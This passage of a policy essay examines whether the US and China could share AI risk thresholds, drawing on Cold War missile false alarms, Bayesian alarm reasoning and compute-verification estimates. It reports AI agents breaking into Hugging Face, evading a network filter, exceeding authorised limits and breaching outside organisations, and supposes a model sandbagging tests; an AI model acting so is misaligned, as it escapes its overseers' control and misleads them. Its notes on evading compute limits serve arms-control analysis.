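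CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from a European think tank, argues that governments should treat advanced AI like other high-risk technologies and set strict thresholds for it. For two rival powers, the case for a measurable threshold rests on four premises:

1. The measurement tracks the danger.
2. It crosses the threshold before the harm happens.
3. The rivals have the same tolerance for the harm.
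4. Crossing the threshold leads to action.

If all four are true, the rivals can agree on a threshold in calm times and avoid arguing about it in a crisis. If any is false, the threshold could lead officials to relax because the reading is low while the danger grows, or to accuse the other side of breaking a promise that the two governments had always understood differently.

### The same capability can carry different dangers

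*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) weighs four factors: the setting in which people use a model, the people or faults that could cause harm through it, what the model can do, and how well a society can withstand the harm. It treats the risk as unacceptable when the first three together exceed the fourth. A model that finds software flaws might therefore be acceptable in a country whose hospitals update their computers promptly but unacceptable in one whose hospitals don't.

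Whether a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, also affects how much risk is acceptable. After publication the developer can't watch how people use the model or withdraw it, and others can train its safeguards away. Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge. A skilled team has to do this only once, because it can give the altered model to unskilled people. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what an expert attacker could extract from an open-weight model, and to set lower capability thresholds for it than for a closed one.

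That advice is sound but awkward for the United States and China, because China's leading developers mostly publish their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their best models private. A single capability threshold would allow more risk from Chinese models than from American ones, but a lower threshold for open weights would restrict Chinese companies first. Since the advice comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, Beijing has less reason to see it as an American attempt to disadvantage China.

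Thresholds based on computing power are easier to agree on than thresholds based on capability. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes special scrutiny for models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and are far more capable than earlier ones. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework already use figures close to the lower end of that range.

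A limit on computing power loosens as algorithms improve. At the rate measured for GPT-2, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, and would fall below the limit with the same abilities. The rate for frontier models may differ, and the Strategic Foresight Group accepts that governments would have to revise the band. Even if the limit were well maintained, inspectors could use it only to choose which models to examine, not to determine which ones are dangerous.

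### Seven months from High to Critical

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set a yellow line below each red line in their joint framework as an early warning, as Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes. A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

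The yellow line is useful only if there is enough time to respond before models reach the red line. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab found no model past its yellow line for cyberattacks. OpenAI, which uses a different scale, first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). The American and Chinese governments took longer than those seven months to negotiate one sentence about nuclear launch decisions. Diplomats who had started work at the first warning would probably have finished too late, though one company's record doesn't establish a general rate.

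Harm can also occur before anyone announces that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI first said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Either agents can cause a serious incident without Critical abilities, or OpenAI already had a model with those abilities and did not yet know it. Neither possibility supports the premise that the threshold comes before the harm.

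Thresholds are hard to set partly because companies have to choose them before they have seen the capability. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes a challenge that traditional risk management does not face, which is preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. OpenAI, for example, had to define its Critical threshold before any model had come near it, whereas a civil engineer can set a flood limit from a century of records.

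### American and Chinese limits compared

The two countries' lists of dangers look very similar. The Strategic Foresight Group names four "ultimate risks": cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) presents this as evidence that the two powers, along with the European Union, India, Brazil and others, are adopting complementary approaches. The red lines of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI cover the same four areas.

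The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, drew five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under that statement, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
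- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 helped to produce, grades risk by a system's intelligence, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. It is non-binding guidance. American company frameworks instead concentrate on the model itself, and often describe their limits loosely. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it arrived at its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind described its misuse thresholds in words rather than numbers.

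| Document | What it sets limits on | Stated response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and at Critical also during development |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Early-warning scenarios (yellow) and unacceptable outcomes (red) | Tighter control, then suspension |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Measures that grow with the grade |
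| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Five forbidden acts or capabilities | No automatic response |
| Strategic Foresight Group | Four ultimate risks, for models above a computing limit | Testing before release, and incident reports |

The agreement on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction is real. All five documents cover both, and a Chinese and an American expert would probably be alarmed by the same test result.

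There is less agreement on persuasion. Neither OpenAI's thresholds nor the five lines from Beijing cover it. Where the word does appear, it could refer to fraud, foreign propaganda or domestic dissent, and two governments that disagree about free speech would disagree about which of these to prevent. Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models it tested in 2025 in the yellow zone for persuasion, so most of the industry would already have triggered a shared early warning set at that level.

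Rival powers could also disagree about what counts as "loss of control". The scientists in Beijing said AI should not improve itself without explicit human approval. At Anthropic, AI now does most of the work on about a quarter of research tasks after a person gives it a general instruction. Anthropic could reasonably count that instruction as approval, but a Chinese official could argue, with some justification, that this is the process the scientists wanted to stop.

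The two countries seem to agree more on how to measure risk than on how much of it to tolerate. Shanghai AI Lab ran the same tests on 18 models, including American ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found that none had crossed a red line. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. This is only one executive's remark, but it is encouraging because he had no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese competitor. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since updated the assessment for five of the original seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks.

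Similar risk measurements won't produce similar decisions. Tse and colleagues expect organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their risk tolerance and circumstances. They were writing about companies deciding whether to publish model weights, but the point applies more strongly to governments, which also have to consider what a rival would do while they waited.

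### What companies did at their thresholds in 2026

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest test so far of whether crossing a threshold leads to action. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reached the High threshold needed adequate safeguards before release. A model that reached the Critical threshold also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified them.

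On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full capability.

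For OpenAI, then, "Critical" meant a release with restrictions. This was consistent with its framework, which requires safeguards but does not ban the capability. The decision may have been right, since defenders also need tools that find software flaws. But a foreign government that had read "Critical" as a promise to stop would have felt deceived. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

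It is also unclear how much of the August pause was due to the threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened a month earlier and would have justified a pause by itself. OpenAI's next pause was not tied to any published threshold. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had said that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this decision to the chatbot query, whereas the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. With news agencies reporting different triggers, a rival's intelligence service would have struggled to work out the rule behind the pause.

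OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence for the fourth premise, because a test result alone led to a costly decision. However, OpenAI had not told anyone in advance what result would make it hold the model back.

A developer can withdraw a promised response to risk, as Anthropic did. Its scaling policy once committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That removes the promise in a close race, when a rival power would most want it kept. Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for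 several weeks in the summer, after its models had breached outside organisations during tests.

These cases suggest that companies will stop for a few weeks after a scare, with or without a pledge, and will restrict access to a model when they lose little by doing so. None of the cases shows a company accepting a long halt that would let a competitor overtake it. The US government did not require one either. GCSP describes a June 2026 executive order that asks developers to give officials up to 30 days of access before release, but the arrangement is voluntary and the order rejects mandatory licensing.

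### Why rivals resist a common threshold

A precise limit binds whoever reaches it first, so the leader has reason to prefer a promise to avoid "unacceptable risk", a term it can interpret for itself. Suppose the leader's best model has a time horizon of 32 hours, the follower's has one of 16 hours, and both horizons double every four months. A limit of 40 hours would stop the leader in about six weeks. The follower would reach it four months later and catch up.

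Suppose the two sides ban any new model above 20 hours but exempt those that already exist. The leader keeps its 32-hour model, and the follower is never allowed to build one. To the follower this looks like a trap, even if the safety argument is sincere. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes suspicion on the American side too, among hawks who think China has reason to concede very little and to draw out negotiations, since long talks delay changes to the status quo.

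Gradual progress makes a limit harder to apply because no single model visibly crosses it. The confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If two governments had set a limit of 24 hours, either could have argued that the model was on whichever side suited it. Testers also seem to lose confidence that a model is safe well before they can show that it is dangerous. When Shanghai AI Lab assessed biological risks in 2025, it was "unable to rule out" that most models had entered the yellow zone. OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra a year later.

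Small risks also add up across releases. If each of ten successive releases carried an independent 0.5% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one would be almost 5%, though no single release would look alarming. Tse and colleagues warn of this and ask developers to review periodically whether the general trend calls for a different threshold.

Another of their recommendations has the opposite effect. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by how much risk it adds to what is already available, so a model that only matches existing tools adds little. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparable model without similar safeguards. This is logical for one company deciding about one release, but when two rivals do it, each release lowers the added risk of the next, and both can move far past their original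 limits without breaking their own rules.

One remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed once the developer can no longer show that its model is below it. OpenAI did roughly this when it tightened controls on Astra before it was sure of the rating. The rule would give earlier warnings and spare governments an argument about exactly when a model crossed the threshold. It would also hold back some harmless models, and a leader that already dislikes precise limits would object to this one even more.

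### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Rival states have agreed on a technical yardstick before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb a "significant quantity". It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that much material:

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
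|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

The IAEA bases its detection goal for each material on how long a state would need to turn it into a weapon, so that each threshold provides the necessary warning. Separated plutonium needs only days or weeks of further work, so inspectors have to check it often. Plutonium in spent fuel needs chemical processing first, which gives inspectors more time.

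The eight-kilogram figure is a convention. Some physicists, including Thomas Cochran, have argued that a skilled designer could build a weapon with far less. The figure has stayed in use because inspectors need a common standard more than a perfect one. So the imprecision of AI measurements does not by itself rule out a shared threshold.

Other differences between plutonium and AI are more serious. Eight kilograms of plutonium has the same explosive potential in any country or decade, whereas a given amount of computing power yields a more capable model each year. Removing plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Tests of AI capability also become less useful as models improve.

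The greatest difference between nuclear safeguards and AI is political. Non-nuclear states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already promised to build no nuclear weapons, so the IAEA only had to decide how much missing material its inspectors should be able to detect. The nuclear powers accepted no such limit on their own weapons programmes. In AI, the United States and China resemble the nuclear powers, since each wants to keep the capability it fears in the other. A numerical risk threshold can't substitute for the kind of political agreement that came first in the nuclear case.

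### Shared readings without a shared verdict

Two international bodies might at least provide risk measurements that both governments trust. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, drew on more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). The UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has 40 members, including two from the United States and two from China.

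Neither body can say when a risk is unacceptable. The General Assembly gave the UN panel a scientific mandate that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", although Tse and colleagues cite the panel's report to support standard risk thresholds. The panel also has weak standing in Washington. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing its members, the Associated Press reported.

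Both bodies are slow as well. The UN panel published preliminary findings in July 2026 and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly reports. The panel can issue shorter briefs in between, but limited access to evidence is a harder problem. According to the panel's own report, even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

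These scientists would be more useful designing the tests than announcing the results. They could agree on the tasks, how much help a model gets and how to count cheating, then let each country's own institute run the tests. Much of the groundwork exists. Shanghai AI Lab already uses Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had a steering committee that included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark from the United States and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen from China.

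Governments would still have to decide what happens when a risk reaches the threshold, and the easiest response to agree on is to consult each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends holding regular exchanges about how each side assesses and reduces the risks of its models, and leaving red lines until the two governments have rebuilt some trust. A threshold that obliges both sides to consult would fit that sequence. They would not need to tolerate the same level of harm, since they would meet to find out how far their tolerances differ. The country ahead in AI would not have to stop and the other would not have to stay behind, so both could accept a precise threshold for consultation much sooner than a limit on development.

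## False alarms and missed alarms

Two governments that agree to consult when an indicator crosses a threshold will often find that nothing was wrong. This would happen even with a very good indicator, because the danger it is meant to detect is rare. Safe months outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small error rate in the safe months produces more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

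Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any month there is a 1% chance that a rival's AI project has entered a dangerous phase. An indicator sounds in 90% of dangerous months and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones. Over 10,000 such months, 100 are dangerous, and the indicator sounds in 90 of them. It also sounds in 495 of the 9,900 safe months. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

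P(danger | alarm) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

The 1% is the prior, the probability of danger before the alarm. Danger is 15 times as likely after the alarm, but the odds against it are still more than five to one. An official who hears that the indicator is wrong in only 5% of safe months could easily conclude that the danger is 95% certain.

A second indicator of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. It would sound in 81 of the 90 true alarms but in only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so when both sound, the probability of danger rises from 15% to about 77%. If only the first sounds, the probability falls to about 2%.

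A second indicator adds little if it draws on the same source as the first. Suppose two intelligence reports rest on one intercepted memo, so the second repeats the first in 98% of true alarms and 90% of false ones. The second report then raises the probability of danger only from 15% to about 17%.

Making the indicator stricter reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. If it sounded in only 1% of safe months and 60% of dangerous ones, about 38% of its alarms would be true, but it would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous months instead of 10.

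The American missile warning system had the same difficulty during the Cold War. Its infrared satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to natural sources of heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, states that between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, the next level up, but had never convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which brings in the president.

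### How likely a danger must be to justify a response

A government that knows the probability of danger, p, still has to decide what to do. If it responds and there is no danger, it pays a cost, C_false. If it fails to respond to a real danger, it pays C_miss. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Responding is therefore cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

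p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

C_miss includes only the harm that the response would have prevented. An attack that would probably fail to stop a rival's project has a low C_miss, however frightening the project is. Some invented costs show how much the required probability varies:

| Response | C_false | C_miss | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the rival government | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
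| Cut hospitals and power stations off from foreign networks for a day | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Attack the rival's data centre | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The single alarm, at 15%, justifies the phone call and the precautions at home, but even two independent alarms, at 77%, do not justify the attack. A government should therefore respond in steps, starting with reversible actions that do little harm if the alarm is false and taking more drastic ones only as the evidence improves.

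In broad outline, duty officers in the American warning system handled the first conference by themselves. At the second, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined and airborne command posts prepared to take off. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, could also order crews to start their engines on ambiguous data. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because bombers had only minutes to escape an attack and the order did not send them towards a target.

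A step that one side can reverse may still alarm the other. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, recounts that journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start their own, and that the official who answered could not rule this out. A phone call has a low C_false partly because nobody mistakes it for preparation to attack.

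The rule needs a prior, and no one has enough experience of AI to supply a reliable one. With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, the single alarm means a 2% chance of danger. With a prior of 10%, it means 67%. Two experts with different priors could therefore agree on everything about the indicator and still give opposite advice. An attack is also more likely during a crisis, which raises the prior, so officials would take the same reading more seriously when a mistake would do the most harm.

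Rivals also weigh errors differently. A government that expects to be permanently subjugated if its rival succeeds might set C_miss for the decision to attack at 81,000 instead of 1,000. Its threshold for attacking would then fall from 90% to 10%, so the single alarm would be enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, warns that such fears could push each side to strike first.

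### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that analysed missile warnings. It included more than 200 missiles from submarines. Missiles launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and those from submarines less. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but according to the National Security Archive, test software had moved onto the live display in a way that NORAD could never reproduce.

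*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is a set of White House memos about a false warning of a missile attack. In it, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, so they did not have to rely on NORAD's screens. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had been ordered up, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

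Brown found the episode reassuring overall. The timing he gave may have been too favourable, since according to a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, however, wrote secretly to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

### June 1980: a faulty chip

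At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's screen soon cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. If the submarine-launched missiles had been real, the officers might have had only minutes before the first one hit.

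NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of test messages in the same format as an attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see the errors.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were getting different figures. The differing figures were partly luck. If the chip had sent the same number everywhere, the matching screens would have looked like independent confirmation, even though the error had a single source.

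The senators concluded that people had corrected the machine's mistake and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, gives a less favorable account of the response. Ending the threat assessment conference's alert took 32 minutes, although NORAD had reported much earlier that its sensors showed nothing. The Pentagon's duty officer also raised the level of the conference after the command posts had stopped believing the data. Hart and Goldwater explained this decision as a way to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but it also prompted an airborne command post to take off in the Pacific.

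The same fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC started its bombers' engines again. The 2023 reconstruction argues that operators follow their checklists even when they have good reason to distrust the screen. It adds that if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached it.

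The false alarms could also weaken the response to a real attack. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and was determined to keep officers from starting to ignore real alarms. NORAD changed the format of its test message, and SAC told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

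### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked the system's warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's sensor.

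The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. Ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the satellites had no independent check during the first part of any attack. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars later showed nothing out of the ordinary, but Petrov had to make his judgement before then.

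Stanislav Petrov reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He also distrusted the new Soviet warning satellites. Both points were sensible, although a real attack could have started with a few missiles meant to blind the radars or kill the leadership.

According to Chatham House, Petrov reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. If he had called it real, the next step might have been a preliminary command, which would have readied the Soviet system for a launch order without ordering a launch. Petrov stopped a false alarm from gaining credibility as it went up the chain of command at a time of severe tension with the West, but the popular story that he alone prevented a nuclear war is overstated. The Soviet Union later used a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from another angle, so that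 sunlight was unlikely to cause false alarms in both satellites at once.

### January 1995: a rocket for studying the Northern Lights

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from an island off Norway. It looked like an American Trident missile on Russian radar. Forden and colleagues explain that the burnt-out third stage trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident there could have set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

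A Trident missile launched from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after the radars detected it. According to an interview in PBS's *Russian Roulette*, the radar crew had never seen a scientific rocket like this one and referred the question to their superiors. The General Staff could not identify it either and activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields and saw no launches, which was strong evidence against a large attack from land. But they could not watch the oceans where Tridents might be, which may explain why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes, almost to the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

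Accounts differ on how close Russia came to a launch. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but treats that claim as open to question. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, reports a general consensus that Yeltsin saw no basis for an attack.

The scientists had told thirty countries, including Russia, about the launch in advance, but the information never reached the radar technicians. It would have led them to consider an attack less likely even before the launch. Any duty to notify a rival, including the superpowers' duty to report unexplained objects on radar, is useful only if the message reaches the people monitoring the warning systems.

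### What AI warning lacks

American missile warning relied on two kinds of sensors. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines and radars detected solid objects, so a flash of sunlight that triggered a false satellite alarm would not show up on radar. AI indicators are rarely this independent. Anthropic's index of research automation, its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its internal capability scores all come from one company. Outside testers can provide a useful check, but they usually depend on the developer for access to unreleased models. A model that recognises tests could also deliberately do badly on several of them, and officials might mistake the low scores for independent evidence of safety.

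Satellite photographs of data centres are a separate source of evidence, but they don't show whether the centres are meant for AI. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts mistake China's preparations for a nationwide cloud service for a surge in AI. More photographs of chip deliveries would make the analysts more confident in that mistake.

Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles because he knew roughly what an American attack should look like. No government has a comparable picture of a dangerous AI project. If a company suddenly publishes less research, it might be hiding a breakthrough, protecting trade secrets or running out of ideas. An intrusion by AI agents is also ambiguous, since a malfunction can look like an attack.

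A missile launch also happens at a definite time, and the missiles would arrive within about half an hour, so even the most confusing false alarm ends quickly. An intelligence explosion has no agreed starting point, so a suspicion about a rival's laboratory could last for months with nothing to disprove it, while each side prepared for the worst.

A slow alarm about a rival's research usually gives a government more time than Petrov had, which it can use to look for a second, independent indicator before doing anything with serious consequences. The government would have much less time if an AI agent were already disrupting its power grid, so it would need to decide beforehand whom to call and which systems to disconnect.

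Recording how AI alarms turn out would also help. Missile officers could learn from thousands of conferences, and Forden and colleagues credit Russia with a valuable database of natural events that can look like a launch. Without such a record for AI, nobody can say whether an indicator's false-alarm rate is 5% or 50%. Even NORAD did not log false messages from its own computers before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought they occurred two or three times a year.

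Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the officers who judge whether an attack is happening from those who respond to it. The same separation would suit AI, because an agency that had spent years preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres might be too ready to conclude that sabotage was needed.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a possible missed alarm

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that surprised many people who had expected Chinese developers to be further behind. AI Frontiers writes that R1 took considerably less money and much less infrastructure to build than American frontier models. DeepSeek credited better algorithms, among other things. The commentary quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief inferred that American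 intelligence agencies had not warned them.

This is weak evidence of an intelligence failure. Officials can be surprised because no one warned them or because they did not read or believe a warning. AI Frontiers says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence agencies. DeepSeek had also made its progress public. It released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3, the model it built R1 on, in December.

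A missed alarm also requires a danger, and R1's release was not an attack or an accident. Observers failed to see how far a rival's capabilities had advanced. That forecasting error matters to a government that fears losing its lead, but it is not a failure to warn of harm.

An analyst who relied on chip counts alone would have underestimated DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could test the model, and testing corrected the mistake. Outsiders could not correct a similar mistake about a secret project this way, because they would have no model to test.

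By the cost rule, the right response to the early signs would have been to assign a few more analysts to read DeepSeek's papers and test its preview. This would have cost very little, so even a small chance that the company was catching up would have justified it.

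## Verifying an indicator inside a rival's programme

A government can't download and test a model it suspects its rival of hiding, as it could with DeepSeek-R1. How much other evidence it can get depends on the indicator. It can confirm the rival's chips and electricity use fairly well from outside. It needs access to the site to confirm what a training run did, and it has to test a model to confirm what the model can do. It can hardly confirm how much of the rival's research is done by AI.

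*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates the computing a developer declares from the computing it doesn't. For declared work, a verifier has to confirm that the developer produced a model in the way it claims and that the model has the required properties. For undeclared work, the verifier has to establish that known data centres do only what their owners report and that there are no hidden ones. An inspector could confirm every detail of a declared training run and still miss a secret data centre.

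### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose two governments agree to report every training run of at least 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in training it reaches perhaps 40% of that speed, because it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs:

chips = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

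*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 chips of this class (Nvidia's H100) draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The run would therefore draw about 29 MW, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into a building of 2,000 square metres but typically needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with an array of them stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a shipping container.

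The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But photographs cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a dangerous model or to run one for customers.

### How the same run could shrink from view

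A developer could stay below 10 MW without any new technique by spreading the run over a year instead of 100 days. The run would then need about 7,900 chips and draw 8 MW.

Better algorithms have the same effect. At the rate measured for GPT-2, the computing needed for a given result halves about every nine months. A model that needs a 29 MW run today would need a run of less than 10 MW in about 14 months.

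The developer could also divide the run among six sites of about 5 MW each. Companies usually train a model in one place because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but newer methods need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten list such low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make any limit on computing harder to maintain.

A limit also misses any computation it doesn't count. Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. If each stage takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the total exceeds 10²⁶, but neither stage does on its own. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds no training and looks like ordinary customer use.

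Governments could respond with a lower limit, but the strictest limit, which covers the most dangerous work, is also the hardest to check from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set an outright ban on training above a certain amount, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A 100-day run at 10²⁷ operations needs 290,000 chips and is almost impossible to miss, while one at 10²⁴ needs only 290 chips, which fit into three containers and draw 0.3 MW.

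Waiting also makes verification harder. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. With more chips, a secret project can reach the capability level at which development paused sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. A training run that takes 100 days on 29,000 chips takes ten days on 290,000. In Gan's model, the pause holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, so cheaper monitoring would make an agreement last longer.

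### Methods and their weaknesses

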